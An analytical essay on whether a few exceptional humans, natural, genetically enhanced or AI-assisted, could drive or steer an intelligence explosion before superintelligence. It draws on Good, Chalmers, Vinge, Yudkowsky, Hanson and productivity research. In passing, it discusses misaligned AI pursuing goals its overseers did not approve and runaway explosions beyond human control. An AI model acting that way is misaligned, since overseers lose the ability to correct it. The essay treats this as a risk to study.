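# Could a small group of exceptional people direct an intelligence explosion before superintelligent AI exists?

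## What the claim says and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which more capable minds create still more capable minds at a rising pace. Most writers on the subject expect AI systems to cause it, because once software is better than human engineers at designing software, each improvement speeds up the next. A less familiar claim is that a few exceptionally capable people could bring the explosion about, or decide its course, before any AI system greatly surpasses the best human minds. They might be natural geniuses, people whose intelligence has been increased by technology, or gifted researchers with strong AI tools.

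### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He had held the idea for some years, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about machine intelligence, finds it in a 1959 text. Good (1962) imagines engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matches a human baby at many times the expense, and then one that matches "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively.

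In the 1965 version, an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructs this reasoning step by step. Let D(x) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can build. He assumes that the cleverest humans, at level h, can build something cleverer than themselves, so D(h) > h, and that cleverer designers can build cleverer things, so D rises with x. Let m = D(h) be the intelligence of the first such machine. Since m > h, D(m) > D(h) = m. The machine can therefore build something cleverer than itself, and so can its successor. Chalmers adds that each designer must also do what it is capable of doing. Disasters, lack of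 inclination or active prevention could stop this, and he calls these "defeaters". He also grants that someone might deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across systems, in which case x and D(x) would not measure anything.

A sequence that always rises can still level off. If successive generations gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain would never pass 20. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink too quickly and design cycles that do not grow too long. Faster computers can shorten the design cycles, which Chalmers treats separately as a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers run on computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. Physical limits would stop the speedup at some point.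 The intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent, and a process that relies on human designers does not get this speedup.

People design the first machine in every version of the argument, including Good's. Anyone who claims a larger role for them has to explain what they do after that. The argument also doesn't require the thing designed to be a machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) tie the explosion to a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. But Chalmers, in his reply to commentaries on his article, writes of each generation of "intelligent systems" creating more intelligent ones, which could include people who improve people. If redesigning brains is an intellectual activity, Good's argument applies to it as well, provided that D(h) > h holds for brains.

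Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the sentence in full, while Chalmers's quotation ends before the condition. The condition concerns who is in charge, which needs its own terms because it is a separate matter from who does the inventing, the subject of the main argument.

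### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) first defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. His later definition, now standard, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Neither definition specifies what the intellect is made of, and Bostrom mentions a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities.

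Because superintelligence requires breadth, a system that outperforms every mathematician but has poor judgement about people doesn't yet qualify. The period before superintelligence, when humans might direct events, can therefore include some very strong AI. Chalmers sets a higher bar. He defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and he calls systems that merely exceed every human AI+. By his definition, this period could include machines more intelligent than everyone in the group supposed to be directing them.

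Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

Driving an intelligence explosion means supplying the thinking that makes it happen, while steering it means deciding its goals, pace and limits, whoever supplies the thinking. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made a similar division before Good's essay. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he expected a partnership in which people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers do the routine work that prepares the way for insight. His division is slightly different, because people who formulate hypotheses are also doing some of the driving. If computers took over the hypotheses and then the evaluations, people would be left with only the goals and criteria.

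Driving an intelligence explosion and steering it are separate roles, and a person or group can have either one without the other. A scientist who publishes the decisive idea, which competitors then take and develop, has driven the explosion without steering it. The Omega Team, a fictional company group in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, steers an explosion while its AI does most of the thinking.

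### Three kinds of exceptional people

Natural geniuses are the simplest option, since they already exist. But that also means their abilities stay within the existing human range, and competing projects can recruit them too.

Enhanced people would get their ability from human intelligence amplification, which is any method that makes living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. The usual candidates are genetic selection and brain implants. Enhanced people could in principle exceed every natural genius, and they are the only one of the three kinds that could form a loop of people improving people. They are also the only kind that does not yet exist in the sense the claim requires.

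Many gifted people use AI short of superintelligence, but it is hard to tell how much of what they achieve is due to their own ability. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. That result would belong to the person and the workstation together, since the person alone is no cleverer than before. As the software does more of the reasoning, until the person at most directs it, their joint achievements show less about the person's ability.

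In Vinge's paper, the term Intelligence Amplification covers enhanced people, people with good tools, and even the internet together with everyone on it. A narrower usage that covers only enhanced people is more helpful here, because an enhanced person keeps the added intelligence when the computer is off and can use it to judge what the computer produces.

### Hard cases

Whole brain emulation is a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. The emulation could be classed as one of the exceptional people or as a machine, and Chalmers counts it as AI. His first argument for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an AI because it reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. It would not be superintelligent at first, since a faithful copy of a brilliant physicist is only as good as the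 physicist. Running it faster would not change that on Chalmers's terms, because he stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence. Vinge does count fast thinking as "weak superhumanity", but he doubts that it amounts to much compared with the strong kind. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

For this question, it is better to follow Chalmers and count an explosion driven by emulations as AI-driven. An emulation's owners can copy it and speed it up, which nobody can do with a living person. If emulations counted as people, the claim that human minds can power an explosion would be far easier to defend, but for reasons that have little to do with humans. The people who own the computers might still steer an explosion driven by emulations.

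Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading series on Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. Ten people working in parallel might finish only a bit sooner than one.

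A large institute could drive an intelligence explosion before superintelligence exists, but it would not count as a small group. If its ten best scientists resigned and work continued at nearly the same pace, the institute was driving the explosion without depending on those ten. If the work stalled instead, the small-group claim would have a real example. The institute's directors are a small group in either case, but they steer the work rather than drive it.

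A chief executive who approves work done by AI supplies almost none of the thinking, so she does not drive the intelligence explosion. She still steers it, by deciding goals, pace and limits, if she chose the objectives, understands enough of the proposals to reject some, and the systems stop when she refuses. She does not steer if she approves everything because she can no longer follow the work, or because a rival would overtake her company during any delay. Misaligned systems would also take steering away from her, though less visibly, by pursuing something other than what she approved. Steering is therefore a matter of degree, and a person's formal position is poor evidence of how much of it they do.

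### From Vinge to the present

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, and based on the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

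He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Improving existing minds ought therefore to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one. Most of the projects he proposed were modest, such as admitting human-computer teams to chess tournaments, writing decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and designing office networks that treat a working group as a single combined organism. Direct links to the brain came later in his list. He estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help a stroke victim, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a megabit per second.

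The argument from ease works for the modest projects, which leave the brain alone, but it is weaker for high-bandwidth links that add to the brain's existing pathways. Vinge himself writes that the problem then becomes "vastly more intractable", because engineers would need to know the fine structure of the tissue and place a great many electrodes in it with extreme precision. Deeper enhancements benefit less from starting with a working human brain, since engineers have to understand the brain before they can build on it.

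Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers objected that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the objection seriously, reasoning that because humans evolved under deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might be more benign than a human one.

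The philosopher David Pearce gives humans a larger role than Vinge did. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he describes people who use specialised AI to help edit their own genes, become better at editing as a result, and edit again. He writes that biological humanity will be the explosion's "driving force".

The purpose of the idea has since changed. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, discussed enhancing people first so that smarter researchers could work on making AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute revived the proposal in 2025, alongside their call to halt the race to superintelligence. Vinge saw amplification as a way to start the intelligence explosion, while these later writers see it as a way to produce people who can align AI before its capabilities rise rapidly.

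### The argument as five premises

Chalmers recommends stating speculative arguments as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they must deny. The claim about exceptional people is stated in that form below.

1. Human minds can power an intelligence explosion, or at least start one.
2. A few exceptional minds make a large difference to it.
3. Someone can find or produce those people in time, that is, before superintelligent AI exists.
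4. A small group can stay in charge of the process.
5. The group would act well.

The driving claim requires premises 1 to 3 to all be true, which makes it more demanding than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all three together about a 34 per cent chance. Premise 1 also combines two claims. Good's story, as he told it, implies that people can start an explosion. The claim that they can power one through repeated rounds is much stronger, and the interesting versions of the driving claim depend on it.

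A small group can direct an intelligence explosion only if premise 4 is true. Premises 1 to 3 are not required, because people of ordinary ability might be in control while AI systems do the thinking. If those three premises are false, a small group could still be in charge, but there would be no reason to expect its members to be exceptional. A good outcome also requires premise 5. If premise 4 is true but premise 5 is false, the result could be the worst case of all, because nobody outside the group could correct it.

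The writers who did most to develop the human route do not endorse all the premises. Vinge accepts a version of premise 1, but he has doubts about premise 5 and expects a runaway "beyond any hope of control" in which people can at most set the initial conditions. Pearce accepts premise 1 outright but disagrees that the group would be small. He thinks it naive to expect gene editing to stay with a "dedicated cognitive elite", because user-friendly tools will let ordinary people take part even though only a small fraction of them will master the underlying code. If he is right, gene editing would produce too many exceptional people for them to form a small group.

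## Whether people improving people could set off an explosion

The first premise is that human minds can power an intelligence explosion, or at least start one. Whether people who redesign brains could do this depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each round takes.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about investment. A mind that becomes more capable can use the added capability to make itself, or a successor, more capable. The returns on cognitive reinvestment are how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces. Yudkowsky was mainly interested in software, but he allowed that the idea could also cover genetically engineered people and people with brain-computer interfaces.

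He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows if it is above one and dies away if it is below. Fermi's reactor had a factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had produced a factor of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, with the same return per step.

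Yudkowsky describes how improving minds could lead to a fizzle, a slow burn or an explosion. In a fizzle, w units of work on improving a mind might yield only log(w) units of extra capability, because each further gain is exponentially harder to find. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908. Reinvesting that yield raises it to log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. Genetic engineering, and even cloning Einstein, would achieve little in this scenario. A slow burn has returns slightly above one and resembles the world economy, which has compounded for a long time without growing explosively. An explosion needs both returns well above one and quick reinvestment.

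Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy it used, more efficient wiring should have led to smaller brains that did the same work on less energy, but brains grew. Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive step, although he admits that his short version of this comparison is badly oversimplified.

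The fossil record is therefore decent evidence that natural selection could keep producing better brains over millions of years. It is weaker evidence that scientists could find the next improvements. *Homo erectus* never used its intelligence to plan the next mutation, so evolution contains no example of the loop that the premise needs, in which improved minds design further improvements. There may also be a level of intelligence below which a species can't reliably improve its own brain. Yudkowsky remarks, in a passage about weak AI, that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. People might have the same difficulty with their own brains, which he likens to "undocumented spaghetti code".

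Recorded history has no example of the loop either. People invented farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains throughout, and they reinvested knowledge, tools and money. Yudkowsky leans towards thinking that the twenty-first century might see about as much technological change as the twentieth if brains stayed as they are and nothing else allowed minds to improve minds. On that view, an explosion powered by people would require improving human minds.

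### How long each round takes

A simple model separates the size of the gains from the time they take. Let the first round of improvement take T years, and let each later round take a fraction k of the time of the one before, because the improved minds work faster or better. The first n rounds then take

T + Tk + Tk² + … + Tkⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k) years.

If k is less than 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total time never exceeds T/(1 − k), however many rounds there are. With T = 2 and k = 0.7, the rounds take 2 years, 1.4 years, 0.98 years and so on. The first five take about five and a half years, and all of them together take less than seven. If k is exactly 1, every round takes the same time. If k is above 1, perhaps because people find the easy improvements first, each round takes longer than the last.

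Now suppose every round includes a wait that better thinking can't shorten. If each improved generation needs 20 years to grow up before it can contribute, n rounds take at least 20n years. With the same figures as before for the thinking, five rounds take just over 105 years. Even infinitely clever researchers would save only the five and a half years spent thinking.

Growth can continue even if each round of improvement takes at least 20 years, and each generation might gain more than the last. But the rounds can't keep coming faster, as an explosion requires. Starting a new group of children every year would not remove the 20-year minimum, because what one group learns about its own improvement would still take that long to reach a group that can build on it.

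Slow rounds are also a competitive disadvantage. Yudkowsky points out that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that gains 0.1 per cent an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over a year. Similarly, a programme that made each generation dramatically smarter could lose to a rival that made tiny improvements to software every day.

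### The case for a biological explosion

Pearce accepts that human generations are too slow for an explosion. He expects genetic selection and engineering of embryos to raise intelligence over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which would be a great change but "not a Biosingularity". The explosion he envisions depends on adults who edit the genes in their own living cells, grow new brain tissue from stem cells and reshape their skulls to make room for it. Their AI tools would let them simulate and adjust a set of changes repeatedly before anyone tried it.

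A forum post, *The biological intelligence explosion*, describes a plainer version of Pearce's loop. Its writer thinks it plausible that within a couple of decades doctors could safely alter dozens or hundreds of genes in enough of an adult's cells to matter. Researchers who took the treatment would think more clearly, which would help them work out which genes to alter next. The writer expects the result to be much more limited than an explosion in AI, because researchers have to work on living brains and can't start again with a different material.

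The physicist Stephen Hsu's *Nautilus* essay *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* describes a loop in which machine learning would identify the genetic variants that affect intelligence, people born with better variants would invent better machine learning, and their methods would improve the next set of genomes. He estimates, very roughly, that setting every relevant variant to its better version would add about 100 standard deviations and produce an IQ of over 1,000. This assumes that many small effects would keep adding up far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived, which nobody has been able to check. An overestimate may not matter much for the loop, though, because a twentieth of the estimated gain would still be 75 IQ points.

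Time is a bigger problem for Hsu than how much room there is for improvement. Better algorithms, which are half of his loop, can arrive within months, but the other half depends on edited embryos, who need to grow up. He grants that modifying a species "one generation at a time" looks harder than tinkering with a machine, but he expects direct edits to DNA to allow rapid advances anyway. Direct edits could make each step larger, but the loop would still have to wait for each generation to grow up.

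### Methods that avoid the wait for children

The forum post *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* says gene editing is about as close as an organism can get to rewriting its own source code, and suggests that people might stay ahead of AI if they started first. A commenter replied that the time people take to grow up and become smart is enough to rule this out, since even 12 years would be an optimistic estimate. A head start wouldn't change the outcome much. A human programme that began 40 years before its software rival would complete two rounds in that time, and the rival in the model above would then finish all of its rounds in less than seven years.

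Other objections in the same discussion matter less for a small group. One commenter notes that each year's births are few compared with the existing workforce, that in vitro fertilisation accounts for only a few per cent of births in rich countries, and that cautious parents would adopt new methods slowly. These are reasons to expect society as a whole to change gradually, but a small group would need only a few dozen remarkable children. It would still have to wait for them to grow up, and with so few children it would learn slowly which changes had worked.

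Iterated embryo selection, a proposed method that repeats genetic selection over several laboratory generations before any child is born, could pack many generations of breeding into a short time. But nobody smarter would be available to improve the method until a child had been born and grown up, so it would produce one large jump per human generation. In the model, it increases the gain from each round without shortening the 20-year wait.

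An enhancement can remove the floor only if it works on people who are already adults. Drugs work on adults within hours, but Pearce observes that their benefits wear off and don't accumulate, so a second round would have nothing to build on. Pearce relies on adult gene therapy because its effects would last. Brain implants would last too, and engineers could replace the attached computer as often as they liked.

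The trouble with implants is that only the computer keeps improving. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that the intelligence of a technologically augmented brain might explode, but that the explosion would take place in the artificial part. The biological part has a fixed capacity, so its share of the thinking would shrink until it became superfluous. An implant can thus remove the floor from the model, but computers would drive the resulting explosion. Of these methods, only adult gene therapy could in principle give short rounds and keep the thinking in human brains.

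### Brains, blood and experiments

Adult gene therapy has to work within a human body, but it would avoid one constraint on brain size. Evolution may have kept heads small partly because larger ones make childbirth dangerous, and that would not limit brain tissue grown in adulthood. Intelligence also depends on more than brain size, which correlates at only about 0.3 with IQ among humans. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size. He adds that a brain 25 per cent larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

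Energy seems to be a looser limit on the brain than it was for our ancestors, because food is now cheap. *The biological intelligence explosion* suggests that a brain could use ten times as much energy as it does now. If the brain now uses a fifth of the body's energy, the body's total use would rise 2.8-fold, and athletes sustain similar increases for hours. A commenter objected that the difficulty is delivering the energy. Blood already leaves the brain with close to the minimum safe level of oxygen, so ten times the energy would require ten times the blood flow, or about twice what the whole body normally uses. The brain would also have to get rid of the extra heat and waste. The author accepted that this could be a real constraint on a tenfold increase. Smaller improvements, or better wiring that uses no more energy, would avoid it.

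Hutter goes further and says that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. By a singularity he means infinite change in finite time, which is much more than an intelligence explosion requires. A process that stopped at several times the ability of any living person would not meet his definition, but it would still transform the world. These limits would therefore eventually stop a biological explosion, but nobody knows at what level, and it could be well above the present human range.

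Slow experiments are the more serious obstacle. Yudkowsky compares them to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, because they could hold back even a very fast thinker. He infers from the fact that most laboratories close at night that researchers' thinking, rather than their equipment, limits progress in most fields. Astronomy is an exception because every minute of telescope time is already used, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little. Research on enhancement looks more like astronomy, because researchers must wait for a living person's brain to respond to a treatment, and perhaps years for side effects to show.

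Pearce concedes that proper trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades and that most proposals would never pass an ethics committee. His biohackers avoid the delay by experimenting on themselves. As an example of what could go wrong, he cites mice that Joe Tsien and colleagues gave extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the change and then alters a second gene to reduce the pain, and he admits that the complications would soon multiply. The number of pairs of edits that might interact rises from 45 with ten edits to 4,950 with 100.

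Self-experimenters would avoid regulatory delays, but they would lose most of the information that a trial provides. Someone who scores a few points higher after a treatment may only have had practice at the test. Mistakes would also be unusually harmful, because a bad edit would damage the brain that has to design the next one. If a careful group allowed only three years per round to check that a treatment was safe and worked, ten rounds would take at least 30 years. That is much less than 200 years, but far more than the seven years in the unconstrained model.

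Good simulations could shorten the experiments, as Pearce hopes. But a simulation accurate enough to predict how an edited brain would reason has to reproduce much of that reasoning, which would make it close to a whole brain emulation. An explosion that ran on emulations would be an AI explosion under the definition adopted earlier.

Enhanced researchers would also have a reason to switch from biology to AI. Commenters on both forum posts expect that after a round or two of enhancement, people with moderately increased intelligence would find it easier to build an AI than to enhance people further. Hsu says that enhanced people may eventually be surpassed, though he expects them to drive change for the next 100 years. Enhanced people could refuse to build AI because they thought it too dangerous, but their own progress would then continue at the pace of human biology, and rivals might not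 refuse. The biological argument therefore supports the claim that people could start an explosion more strongly than the claim that they could drive one through repeated rounds of enhancement.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Computer tools don't require any change to the user's biology, and programmers can change them within days. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set up the Augmentation Research Center at the Stanford Research Institute in California to find out how much such tools could help people. His 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at solving difficult problems. He called his strategy bootstrapping, or getting better at getting better. His team would build tools for its own work and then use them to build better ones.

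In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In 90 minutes they saw the computer mouse, hypertext, on-screen editing and video conferencing, mostly for the first time. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

In 2008, forty years after the demonstration, the laboratory became a test case in a debate about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from that debate. Hanson, an economist, asked his readers to imagine a company named UberTool that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan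 had even a tiny chance. He wrote that sets of tools sometimes go through a burst of mutual improvement, but the bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had been large and sustained enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Engelbart came closer to trying this than any other person Hanson knew of. He saw the potential of the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, before almost anyone else. He also knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he directed a skilled team for years. Yet the team displaced nobody, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders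 and users. He asked why, if this plan was never realistic for a brilliant human team, anyone should expect it to work for a small team of AI minds.

Yudkowsky answered that the mouse "isn't recursive enough". If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, he wrote, the mouse might have set off an intelligence explosion. But the tools changed what people did with their ideas without improving the brains that produced them. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but only a tenth of the labour he hoped to save came from struggling with the typewriter. The true gain would be 2 per cent. The rest of the work is thinking of good sentences and good arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a text editor doesn't affect.

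His second reason was that a small group produces little of the progress it relies on. A laboratory buys its chips and electricity from outside and learns most of its science from other people. If it generates only 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent. The gains also soon stop compounding. If a boost of 50 per cent leads to another of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent, the team becomes about 1.67 times as productive as it was, which is a small gain compared with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

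Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had designed for users like himself, and that nobody else was like him. He contrasted Engelbart's work with the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, a small feature that turned out mediocre after 43 people had some input on it over more than a year. He wrote that no software had yet turned an average user into an Engelbart. If he was right, tools of this kind help exceptional people but don't produce more of them.

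Hanson did not accept the distinction. He argued that many innovations widen the range of things people can deliberately improve, and asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. He also found it hard to believe Yudkowsky's suggestion that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools. He noted that some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old keyboard-driven editor, and doubted that computer science would be very far behind without the mouse.

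Hanson is right that better programming tools help people make better programming tools, so the loop exists. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how strong it is, and neither had measured it. Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, and he admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart.

The case is also an imperfect test of the UberTool plan. Engelbart never claimed his team could take over the world, and he did not hoard his inventions or try to build a dominant company. His funding ran out, so nobody knows what another 20 years of bootstrapping would have produced. The mouse and hypertext eventually spread almost everywhere, and computers now help design their successors, but this happened through the work of millions of people over decades, as part of ordinary economic growth. Still, the case is evidence against the idea that a small group can get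 far ahead of the rest of the world just by seeing the future early and building the best tools for its own use.

This case doesn't show why the group failed to pull ahead, because Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected that result. Their explanations differ on what would happen if a tool or treatment improved thinking itself. Hanson's implies that a small group would still depend on thousands of small insights from outsiders, however clever it became, while Yudkowsky's implies that it might no longer need them. Software that could come up with research ideas, as well as help people write them down, would overcome Yudkowsky's objection to the mouse. But the software would then be doing part of the thinking, and the group's claim to be driving the explosion would depend on what its members could still contribute.

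## How much a few exceptional minds can add to AI research

The second premise is that a few exceptional minds make a large difference to an intelligence explosion. No treatment yet raises anyone's intelligence above the existing human range, so for now the premise depends on whether the best living researchers contribute far more than very good ones. Studies of scientists in general partly answer this, but the answer also depends on how AI laboratories work, because their researchers share a limited supply of computing power.

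### How unequal scientific output is

A small minority of scientists produce much of the literature. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) used the Scopus database to count about 15.2 million people who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of them, or about 1 per cent, published in all 16 years. They wrote or co-wrote 41.7 per cent of all the papers and 87.1 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations.

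William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested an explanation in 1957 after studying publication records at several research laboratories. Publishing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Shockley proposed that the effects of these abilities multiply. A scientist who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight abilities, but not extraordinary at any of them, would then produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

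Publication counts exaggerate differences in ability, though. The head of a large laboratory often signs papers that other people mostly wrote, and early success brings grants and good students, which lead to more success. A better test is what happens to a field when it suddenly loses a leading scientist.

### What happens when a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After an eminent scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss was more closely related to whether the co-authors worked on similar subjects than to whether they worked nearby. This suggests that losing the scientist's ideas affected them more than losing the help of a nearby colleague.

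*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how whole subfields changed after the deaths of 452 star scientists. The star's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. These researchers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's approach while the star was alive.

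Other people took over these subfields after their stars died, sometimes with better ideas. This is fairly strong evidence that a mature field doesn't need its leading figure. It is weaker evidence about founders, because the field keeps a founder's main discovery if she published it before she died. Outsiders could also take over only because they could read the stars' work. A secretive AI laboratory has no outsiders who could step in, so losing its best researcher might set it back much more.

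### What exceptionally gifted children go on to do

Long-term studies of gifted children select people for ability rather than success. The best known is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 of its members about four decades after they scored in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at around age 13. Together, the members had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. That is a remarkable total for a group chosen by a test in early adolescence, although it averages fewer than five articles per person.

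*When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) studied 259 people whose childhood test scores put them in about the top one in 10,000. By age 40, 37 per cent had a doctorate and 9 per cent held a patent. Only 4.3 per cent, or about 11 people, had tenure at a research-intensive university. Many of the others had become senior figures in business, law or medicine, so the low share in research partly reflects their choice of career.

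Robertson and colleagues (2010) divided the top 1 per cent in ability into quarters and found that the highest quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents, and to publish more science, than the lowest. This contradicts the view, once held by some psychologists, that extra ability stops mattering above a certain threshold. But a high score is a poor way to pick out the very few people who will transform a field. In 1921 Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 high-scoring Californian children. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but Shockley and the physicist Luis Alvarez, whom he had tested and rejected, later did.

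A laboratory that hires proven researchers can judge them by their track records instead of childhood test scores, but everyone else can see the same records and bid for the same people.

### Small teams and large ones

A group of exceptional people might also benefit from being small. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and scored each one by how later work cited it. A paper scores close to 1 if later work cites it but not its sources, because it has probably replaced them. It scores closer to −1 if later work cites it together with its sources, because it has probably extended existing work.

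Small teams produced more disruptive papers in every period. As teams grew from one person to 50, the disruptiveness of their papers fell by about 70 percentile points. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this drop, and the same individuals did less disruptive work when they joined larger teams. Large teams built on recent, popular results and attracted attention quickly, while small teams drew on older ideas and their work took longer to be recognized, and often never was.

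These results are about team size, not talent, and a field also needs people to develop its disruptive ideas. For example, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, after training their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips. Thousands of engineers, backed by enormous sums of money, then built the present AI industry on it.

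### The case for a missing idea

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a small team could get much further than the inventors of the transformer did. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a few people build a superintelligent machine with modest equipment. He argues that human brains must run a very powerful learning method, because they invented language, farming and science without any earlier civilisation to copy. He thinks the core of this method is fairly simple, and that large language models, which imitate vast amounts of human writing, work differently.

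If someone found this method, Byrnes expects it would need far less computing power than current systems and would look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous. His rough guess is that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years, without a large company or much outside help.

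The brain proves that a general learner can run on about 20 watts, but not that its method is easy to find, and neuroscientists have been looking for a long time. A working brain may also depend on many inherited details, such as what infants find interesting, that researchers would have to get right. Good ideas can also be hard to recognise before the hardware is ready. The main ingredients of modern neural networks existed in the 1980s, but most researchers did not adopt them until faster computers made their potential clear.

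If Byrnes is right, a few people could start an intelligence explosion, but their machine would soon be doing most of the thinking.

### Many small contributions

Hanson thinks that AI, like Engelbart's tools, needs many small contributions. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a mind is capable mostly because of the many particular facts and skills it contains, and less because of a clever overall design. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984. If he is right, a group with one great insight would still lack almost everything a capable mind has to know.

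Language models partly support both sides. They need an immense amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a fairly general learning method can absorb it from text, so engineers did not have to enter it by hand.

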